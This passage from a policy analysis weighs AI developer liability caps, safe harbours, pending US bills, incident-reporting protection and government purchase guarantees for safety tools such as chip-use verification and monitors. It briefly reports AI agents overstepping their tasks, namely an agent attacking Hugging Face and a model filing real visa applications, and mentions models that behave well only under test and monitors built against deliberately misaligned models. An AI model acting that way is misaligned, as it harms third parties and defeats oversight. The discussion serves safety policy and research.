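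Starting in 1975, Congress replaced most of the government's promise with a second layer of industry-funded insurance. If an accident uses up the first layer, every reactor operator in the country owes a payment called a retrospective premium. The first layer is now $500 million per site. The second can require about $158 million for each reactor, plus a surcharge, which brings the overall ceiling to roughly $16 billion. Congress renewed the Act in 2024 for another 40 years.

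If damages exceed the ceiling, current law commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, but victims have no automatic right to further payment. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, describes a stronger government backstop above these layers, one that ensures compensation for victims. No American accident has come close to reaching the ceiling, and operators have never had to pay the retrospective premiums.

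Companies said they needed the liability limit, received it, and then built reactors. This is better evidence that companies entered the market than a count of SAFETY Act approvals, since insurers had refused to cover the full risk. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because the companies had an interest in overstating their reluctance, and the government also paid for reactor research and guaranteed a market for uranium. As with vaccines, the liability limit came with a promise to buy.

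Price-Anderson's treatment of suppliers might also suit AI monitors better than the SAFETY Act's. Its insurance covers anyone who may be liable for the accident, including the maker of a faulty valve, and the operators pay for nearly all of it, so a small supplier doesn't need to insure itself against a meltdown. The SAFETY Act, by contrast, protects the customer and leaves any remaining liability with the seller. If AI followed the Price-Anderson approach, a monitor's maker wouldn't have to fear ruinous liability, while the frontier developer would still have to pay for insurance against accidents and so would still have a reason to reduce them.

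### Did protected firms take less care?

None of these programmes allows a good comparison of accident rates with and without liability protection, so most of the evidence on moral hazard is about incentives and safety requirements.

In the earlier example, an improvement that halved the chance of disaster would save the rich company $5 million a year in expected damages. With a $50 million cap, it would save only $125,000, and the company's insurer would keep that saving unless it lowered the premium. The small firm could have a stronger incentive with the cap, because without it the improvement was worth only $50,000 to the firm. A certified seller with a complete defence would save almost nothing in damages from the improvement, so DHS's checks would have to replace nearly all of the lost incentive.

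Those checks seem to change how some applicants work. Venable's *The SAFETY Act As Important a Tool as Ever* (2018) reports that companies have to formalise their processes, tighten hiring requirements, and add training and quality control. Venable is a law firm writing in favour of the Act, so this is not independent evidence, but an application that requires data on effectiveness could plausibly have such effects. Venable also notes that sellers often have to argue that their product is the reason no attack happened. Companies that make monitors to prevent rare AI disasters would face the same difficulty. DHS can test whether a scanner finds explosives, but a similar test for a monitor would need convincing imitations of the behaviour it is meant to catch.

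The PREP Act relies mainly on the FDA to keep unsafe products off the market. A manufacturer still needs the agency's permission to sell, and it may care about its reputation, but ordinary carelessness does not expose it to damages. Relying on the FDA is riskier in an emergency, when the agency may have to authorise products on less evidence than usual.

The 1986 Act allows some lawsuits against manufacturers over faulty production and inadequate warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The majority thought federal agencies and the compensation scheme provided other ways to improve designs. The dissenting judges replied that nobody would then make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. Their objection would apply strongly to AI monitors, because a design that was reasonable when a regulator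 approved it could be out of date within months.

Nuclear operators had the most outside supervision. They needed a federal licence, and Reddy reports that the insurance pool sent engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. Retrospective premiums also gave each operator a financial reason to care about accidents at other companies' reactors. Reddy credits this shared liability with helping to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices its own safety. But the institute was founded in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident and four years after Congress introduced the premiums, so the accident and the threat of stricter regulation probably mattered more. Reddy gives no figures separating the insurers' effect on safety from the regulator's.

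## Would limiting AI developers' liability produce more safety work or less?

Past programmes offer little direct evidence on moral hazard, but its effect on a single decision is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that its model will cause $5 billion of harm. For $10 million, it could add a monitor that cuts the chance to 0.5%. The monitor would prevent $25 million of harm on average, well above its cost, so a developer that cares only about expected profit would buy it if it had to pay for all the harm it causes.

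With a liability cap of $1 billion, the monitor would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. In general, a developer buys a measure that costs $x$ and lowers the probability of harm by $\Delta p$ if

$$\Delta p \times \min(H, K) \ge x$$

Here $H$ is the size of the harm and $K$ is the most the developer could have to pay. For this monitor, the cap would have to be at least $2 billion.

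A cap weakens the incentive even more for measures that limit the size of an accident. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from a disaster from $5 billion to $2 billion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the system is worth $30 million to the public. A developer whose liability is capped at $1 billion would owe that amount either way, so it would save nothing by installing the system.

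Developers also have reasons other than lawsuits to avoid disasters. If the disaster would cost this developer another $1 billion in lost customers, the monitor would save it an expected $10 million in total even with the cap, just enough to justify the price. With complete immunity, the developer would have to expect $2 billion in lost business for the monitor to be worth buying.

### What a safe harbour changes

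A safe harbour can restore the incentive to buy the monitor. If having the monitor exempts a developer from all liability, buying it saves the developer the whole $50 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. The developer would therefore buy the monitor even at $40 million, although it prevents only $25 million of harm.

Once a developer qualifies for a liability safe harbour, it has no legal reason to do more safety work. Suppose $2 million of extra testing would cut the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%, preventing $5 million of harm on average. A fully liable developer would pay for the testing, but one in the safe harbour would not, because it owes nothing for the harm either way.

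| Rule | Saving from the monitor ($ million) | Further saving from the testing ($ million) | What the developer buys | Expected harm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 25 | 5 | Monitor and testing | 20 |
| Cap of $1 billion | 5 | 1 | Neither | 50 |
| Safe harbour that requires the monitor | 50 | 0 | Monitor | 25 |
| Safe harbour that requires only a $1 million safety report | 0 | 0 | Report | 50 |

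Adding the safety spending to the expected harm gives a total cost of $32 million under full liability, $35 million under the safe harbour that requires the monitor, and $50 million under the cap. In this example, a safe harbour with a well-chosen condition is nearly as good as full liability. It would be just as good if the regulator knew about the extra testing and required that too. But a developer usually knows more about its own model than a regulator does, and the safe harbour gives the developer no reason to look for further improvements.

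The last row assumes that the safety report changes only the developer's legal position. The developer would still pay for the report, because spending $1 million on it would avoid $50 million in expected damages.

A safe harbour also means that the maker of a better monitor first needs the regulator to accept it, whereas under full liability the maker can sell it to any developer that believes it works. A developer might pay up to $50 million for the only monitor that qualifies for the safe harbour, but nothing extra for a better monitor that doesn't qualify.

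### Developers that couldn't pay anyway

Liability caps reduce care most at the richest companies, because a judgment-proof firm already behaves as if it had a cap. A developer with $1 billion in assets and no insurance would save $5 million with the monitor and wouldn't buy it, so a legal cap of $1 billion wouldn't change its decision. For a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the same cap would remove 80% of the legal incentive to buy the monitor.

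Safe harbours are also less attractive to firms with few assets. For the smaller developer, protection from the lawsuit is worth 1% of its $1 billion in assets, or $10 million, which barely covers the cost of the monitor. A developer with $500 million in assets would value the protection at $5 million, so it would go without the monitor and risk the lawsuit.

A large enough harm makes even a rich developer judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages, but it may still buy cheap safety measures. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the monitor would save the public $5 billion on average. A developer with $200 billion in assets would value the monitor at $1 billion, a hundred times its $10 million price. The developer would turn down an equally effective measure that cost $2 billion. If its liability were capped at $1 billion, it would again value the monitor at $5 million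 and wouldn't buy it.

### When the developer might win in court

So far the example assumes that a court would make the developer pay. In practice, victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm, or that the developer should pay rather than the customer or criminal who used it. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays as the administration turns to legal liability to enforce AI safety.

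If the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of having to pay, the monitor would save it an expected $7.5 million and the testing $1.5 million, so it buys neither. Both become worth buying when the chance reaches 40%. The safe harbour is worth $50 million times that chance, so the developer would buy the required monitor if the chance were 20% or more.

| Chance that the developer would have to pay | What it buys under ordinary liability | What it buys if a safe harbour requires the monitor |
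|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20% to 40% | Nothing | Monitor |
| Above 40% | Monitor and testing | Monitor |

A safe harbour can therefore increase safety work when developers think they would probably win in court but aren't too sure of it. If they expect to lose, it reduces safety work. It's hard to know which situation applies until courts have decided more cases about harm from frontier models.

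The calculation also assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was. Under the more usual negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A well-informed court would expect both the monitor and the testing, because each costs less than the harm it prevents, so a developer that had bought both would owe nothing. Negligence then resembles a safe harbour whose conditions a court sets after the accident. The court can consider tools that a regulator hadn't thought of, but the developer has to guess what the court will expect, and might overspend on precautions that would look good to a jury.

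Voluntary promises may affect what courts expect. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. A developer that skipped the audits might then find it harder to persuade a court that it had been careful. If this raised the developer's chance of having to pay from 30% to 45%, the developer would buy both the monitor and the testing.

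### The proposals so far

American lawmakers have proposed both limiting and extending developers' liability. The table lists the main proposals and their status as of December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protect developers when professionals use their models | Introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Protect developers with a private certificate, in its original form | Signed into law in September 2026 |
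| Illinois SB 3444 | Protect frontier developers from claims over the largest harms | Introduced in the state senate in 2026 |
| White House advice | Reduce the legal risk of reporting cyber incidents | Given to agencies in November 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Make developers liable for defective AI systems | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Create a similar liability, among many other rules | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
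| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Create a duty to guard against catastrophic risks | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |

Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that Democrats will then have a majority in the House. That may help the CLAIM Act, which comes from a House Democrat, but the bill would still need the Senate's approval and, barring a veto override, the president's.

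### Bills to protect developers

The RISE Act, from the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, covers cases where a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI model to serve a client. The developer would be immune from lawsuits over the model's errors if it had published documents explaining how the model works and where it tends to fail. A reckless or dishonest developer would lose the protection. The professional would still be responsible for the advice.

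Supporters of limiting liability hope it will make AI more widely available in fields such as medicine. Full liability can deter a developer from releasing a useful product, because the developer pays for every mistake but can't charge for all the benefit. If a diagnostic model made fewer mistakes than doctors, wider use could prevent harm even if its developer were immune from liability.

The RISE Act's condition is mainly that developers publish information, like the safety report in the example. But buyers could use that information. If a hospital bore the loss from bad advice, it might pay up to $25 million more for a model with the monitor, which would give the developer a reason to add it. This depends on the buyer being able to tell that the monitor works. A large hospital might manage that, but a doctor working alone probably couldn't. The Act has less bearing on catastrophic misuse,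 which would seldom involve a professional serving a client.

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's plan, in that a private certificate would give developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A private certifier could update its requirements faster than a legislature could, and might add the $2 million of testing soon after someone invented it. But it would also have to refuse to certify its own customers if they didn't do the testing. The bill changed after its introduction, so this analysis may not apply to the law signed in September 2026.

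Illinois SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from claims over "critical harms", meaning harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would have to publish its safety protocols and reports, and would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill.

Such a law could give developers clarity about what they must do and let outsiders see their safety plans. The law is harder to defend on the grounds that lawsuits do little to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for. In the earlier example with $1 trillion of harm, a developer with $200 billion in assets has a strong reason to buy a $10 million monitor, even though it could pay only a fifth of the damages.

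The exception for recklessness would preserve some of the incentive. If skipping the monitor meant a 20% chance that a court would find the developer reckless, buying it would save $10 million on average, just enough to justify its price. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so the chance would be higher if the company's engineers had recommended the monitor in writing, which could make the company reluctant to ask for their advice.

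SB 3444 also differs from one version of Ball's plan, which would protect developers only from smaller claims. The Illinois bill's protection would apply only above a damage threshold, so a developer could owe nothing for a $5 billion disaster but face $900 million of claims if its emergency shutdown system kept the damage to that amount. A developer is unlikely to let a disaster grow to avoid a lawsuit, because it would lose too much else. But the bill would weaken its financial reason to install the system beforehand.

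### Protection for companies that report incidents

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced in October 2026, began by threatening developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that it told them to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". At a meeting on 12 November, the task force turned to reducing the legal risk of reporting incidents.

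News reports disagree about which companies would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story based on an official statement, describes options for letting banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It treats reporting standards for AI developers separately. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* similarly says the task force is encouraging regulators not to act against companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed.

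A third account says the protection was meant to get AI companies to report cyber incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, summarising a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for such incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer. The first reading is better supported because it matches the official statement, but the advice may cover both groups. Either way, the advice to federal agencies concerns what regulators do and can't by itself stop victims from suing.

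Protecting a bank that suffers an AI attack doesn't reduce the AI developer's liability. It removes one of the bank's reasons to buy better defences, though the bank still bears its own losses. According to Geller, the task force argues that the risks have changed for organisations whose protections were reasonable only a short time ago. This is a good reason to be lenient about an attack that happened before a bank could adapt, but it weakens as time passes, so a 12-month limit makes sense if agencies stick to it.

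For AI developers, it matters whether the government protects the report of an incident or waives the penalty for the incident itself. Suppose the developer in the example has a near miss, and four other developers have the same weakness. If a report would persuade each of them to buy the $10 million monitor, the public would gain $60 million after subtracting the cost of the monitors. The developer that reports gains none of this, so even a small expected fine could deter it from reporting.

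A rule that regulators can't use the report against the developer would remove that obstacle to reporting. The developer would still have a reason to prevent incidents that investigators could prove with other evidence. If reporting instead exempted the developer from all regulatory penalties, it could skip the monitor and report the disaster afterwards.

Developers have often been slow to report incidents. After OpenAI's agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further incidents, often weeks or months late. CNA adds that some came to light only because independent researchers found them first. But companies sometimes report incidents without a promise of protection. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website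 in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and it disclosed the incident publicly in October.

Legal protection may not be enough to get developers to report bad news, because such news also drives away customers and damages public trust. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026) cites the technology site The Next Web's view that the industry is unlikely to volunteer bad news. A penalty for staying silent would give developers a more direct reason to report.

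Companies may also doubt that the protection will last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some monitoring and sharing of threat information, but it is due to expire in December 2026. Infobae reports that the government has not made clear whether the new protection would replace or extend it. A company that reports an incident near the end of a 12-month policy can't be sure what regulators will do after the policy expires.

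In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. Consumer Reports warned that this could let developers create harmful products without regard for the consequences, and argued that companies should be legally responsible for design choices that increase the risk of harm. That objection applies to excusing a developer from liability for an incident, but much less to protecting the developer's report of the incident.

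### Bills to extend liability

Several lawmakers want to make lawsuits against developers easier to win. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act as a way for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents cause harm. A third party such as Hugging Face may have had no contract with the developer whose agent attacked it, and so no chance to negotiate safety terms beforehand. Liability would make the developer take third parties' losses into account.

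In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability could influence executives even at a firm that couldn't pay damages, because they could be punished themselves.

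Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. This power applies before any harm happens, so it doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay damages. The draft would also override state AI laws. If those included rules that let victims sue, the bill could reduce developers' liability in some cases while appearing to extend it.

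Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would combine negligence, strict liability and claims over broken warranties. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) reports that the draft would also fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in mandatory federal evaluations. The law firm sees a tension between the draft's promises about innovation and its substantial compliance and litigation costs. Those costs could also reduce safety work, since a company may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on engineers.

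The most detailed text is the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, U.S. Senate, 2025). According to its findings, unpredictable liability endangers both public safety and businesses, which is close to the argument that supporters of liability limits make for clarity. But clear rules don't have to be lenient. Under the bill, a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings, for breaking an express warranty, or for selling an unreasonably dangerous defective product. The last kind of liability is strict and covers misuse the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

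The bill treats safety rules almost as the reverse of a safe harbour. If a system breaks an applicable safety rule, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. If the system complies, the court may consider that but can still find it defective. In the example, a developer that installed the required monitor could still be liable for the remaining 0.5% chance of disaster, so it would have a reason to pay for the extra testing.

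To win a claim over careless design, a victim would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold the system. A new safety tool could make this easier to prove. Once a good monitor is on the market, a developer that leaves it out is more exposed to lawsuits, which should increase demand for the monitor. That exposure could also make developers reluctant to help create a tool they would then be under pressure to buy.

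The bill would also partly deal with judgment-proof developers. If a developer is insolvent, the victim could recover from the deployer, the company that uses or operates the AI system. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer, but would probably recover little. Deployers would therefore have a reason to insist on the monitor before buying from a small developer. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which developers could otherwise use to cap their own liability.

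Some of the bill's provisions have little to do with incentives. For example, it would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier. This could compensate more victims, but it can't change what precautions companies took before the harm. The prospect of such a law might still make developers more careful while Congress debates it.

The U.S. Senate bill could also hurt toolmakers, because it applies to AI systems in general and many safety monitors are AI systems. A small company whose monitor missed an attack might face the same strict liability as the developer of the model that carried it out. Congress could avoid this by limiting the toolmaker's liability while leaving the developer fully responsible for the harm.

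## Which AI safety tools could a government specify and buy?

A government that promises to buy a monitor has to define "good enough" beforehand, with a test that a useless product would fail, whereas a court can decide after an accident whether the monitor was good enough. Devices that verify how AI chips are used come closest to allowing such a test, and methods for aligning models are furthest from it. As of December 2026, no government appears to have made a purchase guarantee for any AI safety tool, although American or European tender records could contain one that has gone unnoticed.

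| Tool | Likely users | What already sells |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that verify how AI chips are used | Governments, and data centres whose clients want proof | Chips that can prove they are genuine and show what code they run |
| Protection for model weights | Frontier developers and security agencies | Defences against ordinary thieves |
| Automated hardening of critical software | Power companies, hospitals, banks, and volunteers who maintain free software | Security software and testing, to those who can pay |
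| Independent evaluations | Governments, developers and large customers | Testing of particular models |
| Methods for understanding or aligning models | Mostly frontier developers | Probably little, since developers do much of this work themselves |

### Devices that verify how chips are used

A data centre can train new AI models or run finished ones (inference). If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would want proof that the other's data centres were only doing inference. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group has also argued for retrofitting data centres so that they can only do inference.

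*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that checking data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in each data centre, plus a separate facility that both sides had inspected. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that checks a random sample of recorded computations. The system could distinguish training from inference, or confirm that a data centre ran only approved models.

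The clearest performance targets come from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. It argues that any one of these would probably slow training substantially, given today's methods:

- proof that approved work accounts for more than 95% of the servers' computation
- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes
- rechecking outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data

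The essay's author knew of no prototype that met any of these targets. The best rechecking still allowed about 1% hidden data, a hundred times the target. A later, more optimistic addition to the essay predicts prototypes of some of the measures within months.

A government could write any of these numbers into a contract, but a device that met them all might still not prevent secret training, because the other country could have an undeclared data centre. A reader raised this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft about verification between rival states. The author agreed that the problem was very important but considered it more political than technical. A purchase guarantee for these devices would therefore achieve much less without some way to track chips.

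Location checks are easier to specify. Longview Philanthropy, which offered $2–10 million in grants for verification hardware, wanted a prototype that could locate a chip to within about 100–500 kilometres. That would often be enough to show whether a chip had left the country. Any test of the device would have to include attempts to fake the location, because export controls need a device that works even when the chip's owner is dishonest.

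On how hard the attackers should try, Longview draws on earlier research that sorts adversaries by how much they mind getting caught. Ordinary companies mostly don't look for ways to break the rules, while a hostile state that doesn't care about detection could probably defeat any device in its possession. The devices are most useful against someone who would cheat only in secret, so they can be breakable as long as breaking them is likely to leave evidence.

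According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Some can also show what code is running in a protected area. Ammann and Dalrymple add that developers could use such hardware to prove that a model had passed certain safety evaluations without revealing its secrets. A government that paid for these features would mostly be buying what chip companies already sell, so it would get more for its money from a device that still works when the chip's owner wants it to fail.

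### Model weights and critical software

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a design for protecting them, with strictly separated systems and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says engineers could build it today with proven technology. But the design limits connectivity, keeps the software unchanged and restricts physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial developer that changes its software every week would probably not want it. A government could order such a data centre for its own use, which is much simpler than guaranteeing to buy something nobody has invented.

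A device that limits how fast data can leave a server is easier to add to an ordinary data centre. At 100 kilobytes a second, stealing 500 gigabytes of weights would take about 58 days. A seller could meet that limit on the main connection but leave another route open, such as the one engineers use for maintenance. Longview suggests competitions in which some teams build limiters and others try to defeat them, potentially for substantial rewards. Paying the attackers is a good way to find routes the specification missed.

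Automated hardening means using software, increasingly AI, to find and repair flaws in programs that hospitals or power grids depend on. A buyer could test a tool by planting flaws in a program, counting how many the tool repairs, and hiring people to attack the result. The buyer would also need to check that the program still works, since a tool could remove a flaw by disabling the feature that contained it. Paying for each repair would be a mistake, because the seller would concentrate on the easiest flaws rather than the ones attackers are likely to use.

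Companies with money already buy security products, so a guarantee would make the most difference to volunteers who maintain widely used free software. Some flaws are better dealt with in hardware. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) includes £18 million in push funding for hardware security research, in areas such as memory security, but doesn't promise to buy the results. It also promotes CHERI, a British technology that builds protection into the processor and can eliminate whole classes of vulnerability.

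### Evaluations and alignment methods

A clean report from an independent evaluator might mean that the model is safe or that the test was weak. A government could check the evaluator by giving it some models with planted dangerous behaviour and some without. An evaluator that calls every model dangerous would fail on the harmless ones. But an evaluator that can only recognise planted behaviour might pass and still miss dangerous behaviour that arose on its own.

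A government can buy much of this work through ordinary contracts. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a platform that Britain's defence ministry developed with Advai, a private company, to compare up to 100 models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. A purchase guarantee makes more sense for an evaluation method that doesn't exist yet, such as one that reliably detects deception.

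Methods for understanding or aligning models vary widely in how easy they are to test, and Delaney's *AI safety prizes* places AI control between hardware and alignment. A contestant might have to use a weak model to build a monitor that catches harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned model. The rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget. A seller could tune the monitor to the quirks of the test model, so the final test would need to use models the seller had never seen.

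Some interpretability problems also have answers that a judge can check. Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a model they had altered. Judging was easy because they already knew the trigger. But finding a planted trigger doesn't prove that a method can explain a model nobody has tampered with. Delaney also warns that researchers may abandon a technique within a year, which would leave a prize for it with little purpose.

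Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment itself in enough detail for a technical prize. A model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, so a product that only trained models to pass tests could win the money. One alternative is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only when a varied panel of safety researchers agrees that someone has solved alignment. Delaney prefers to reward smaller advances, since progress is likely to come in many steps.

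### The proposals and the objections

Delaney's first choice for a prize is verification of how chips are used, and IFP also recommends prizes for this. A sponsor could promise to buy a fixed number of retrofits that restrict a data centre to inference, or reward a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets.

Delaney lists several objections to prizes. Contestants will exploit a badly written target, and the money may draw people away from more important work. Competing teams have a reason to hide early results, including failures, so they repeat each other's work. Some of the best researchers may also lack the money to work for years in the hope of winning.

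These objections are stronger for some tools than others. Secrecy does more harm in alignment research, where everyone can learn from a failed idea, than in manufacturing a device. For hardware, lack of money is probably a more serious obstacle than secrecy.

One of Delaney's arguments for prizes is that a philanthropist whose investments are growing very quickly could pay a prize later instead of giving a grant now, which might more than double the money's effect. A reader objected that this works only if the philanthropist expects higher returns than the people competing for the prize. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year.

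Delaying payment is usually a disadvantage for a government, because a firm discounts a promised payment more heavily than a government that can borrow cheaply does. Delaney's timing argument may therefore support prizes from AI philanthropists but not from governments.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, published *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), which gives advance market commitments a smaller role. It proposes federal research on unexpected model behaviour, hardware security and interactions between many AI agents. The market is likely to neglect research on these interactions, partly because it may be unclear who is liable when several agents cause harm together.

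Kraprayoon would match funding to the maturity of the technology. Basic research would get quick grants, while advance market commitments would be for technologies with clear milestones, such as secure environments for large training clusters. Two federal agencies would also lead a research consortium, in which companies would contribute access to their models and keep the commercial rights to the results. The division between grants and commitments is sensible, but the memo gives the commitments only one sentence, with no quantity, price or test. A secure cluster is also hard to define, because "secure" depends on who is attacking and for how long.

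### What governments have actually bought

Britain has come closest to such a guarantee, but for new inference chips rather than safety tools. Its hardware plan includes a £150 million advance market commitment, which the government intended to award in summer 2026. The government wants to give chip companies, especially British ones, an early customer.

The commitment suggests that a government can write this kind of promise for AI hardware. But a chip is easier to test than a verification device, because the government can run a model on the chip and measure speed and energy use. The chip's owner also wants it to work, while the owner of a data centre may want a verification device to fail.

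Another British scheme is more closely related to safety. *Offer Beyond Investment*, from Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies, describes contracts for small firms to develop products for public bodies. One of its four challenges is adopting AI agents safely. Firms can propose a way to judge the risk of a particular agent, a way to reduce that risk through monitoring and controls, or both. The description includes no pass mark, which is reasonable for research, but a purchase guarantee would need to be far more specific.

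ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre is a partner in the agent challenge and that small firms would receive upfront payments. These contracts therefore look more like push funding than a promise to buy a finished tool. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reports that the first two awards, announced on 2 December 2026, were £3.1 million for running AI across defence systems and £2 million for cheaper computing. Neither was for agent safety, though another round was due to open on 7 December.

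Britain's technology department, DSIT, has also published an early notice for a possible £19.5 million agreement covering frontier AI research services. This is ordinary procurement at the planning stage and does not guarantee that the government will buy anything.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a US Commerce Department centre has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release. The report mentions no purchase, and the agreements don't guarantee income to independent toolmakers. They could reduce toolmakers' sales if developers rely on the government's tests instead of paying for others.

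### What an order might say

The hypothetical verification device from earlier, with its $60 million development cost and 30% chance of working, can serve as an example. This order is for the inference-only version:

| Term | Illustrative version |
|---|---|
| Product | A device that fits an existing server rack and raises an alarm if the rack trains a model |
| Quantity | 10,000 devices, one for each rack |
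| Price | $50,000 each, including installation |
| Adversarial test | The device must catch at least 177 of 181 hidden training runs and raise no false alarm in 3,000 honest runs |
| Deadline | Three years to pass the test and deliver |
| Certifier | A laboratory with no financial interest in any seller, which keeps the test runs secret |
| Cancellation | The government may decline devices that have passed, but still pays $36,000 for each |

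If each rack accounts for $5 million of its data centre's cost, the order covers data centres worth $50 billion and costs 1% of that. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives a roughly similar figure, estimating that equipment for copying traffic inside a data centre would add about 0.2–1.5% to its cost. A complete verification system would need more than that equipment. At 0.2%, the order would bring in only $100 million, far too little to justify the development.

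The test has to reject bad devices without rejecting too many good ones. Catching all of 59 hidden training runs would show, with 95% confidence, that a device catches at least 95% of such runs. But a good device that catches 99% would fail that test about 45% of the time, because a single miss means failure. That risk would raise the margin the firm needs to make the investment worthwhile from $338 million to about $610 million.

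A longer test that allows a few misses works much better. A device that catches 95% of hidden runs has just under a 5% chance of catching at least 177 of 181, while one that catches 99% has a 96% chance. The margin the firm needs falls to about $351 million. If each device costs $14,000 to make and install, the firm would earn a margin of $360 million on the order, which is just enough. This assumes that only one firm is competing, since rivals would each have to allow for the chance of losing.

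The test includes honest runs because a device that always raised an alarm would catch all the training it was meant to detect. Passing 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm shows, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is below one in a thousand. Even at that rate, 10,000 devices each making one check a day would produce an average of ten false alarms daily. If the devices were checking compliance with an international agreement, each false alarm could cause a diplomatic dispute.

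These percentages apply only to the kinds of cheating that the attackers tried, so the attackers should have the device's design, several months and a cash reward for every training run they hide. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a useful small-scale model. The company plans a demonstrator with 16 Nvidia chips and says it will publish the attackers' results, including the failures. But Lucid Computing is a vendor, so a government would still want an independent certifier, and for an agreement between rival states, both would have to trust that certifier.

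The cancellation payment equals the firm's margin on each device, so the firm loses nothing if the government cancels after the test. If the firm trusted this term completely, it would raise its estimate of the chance of payment from 90% to 100%, and the margin it needs would fall from $351 million to $316 million.

### When AI changes before delivery

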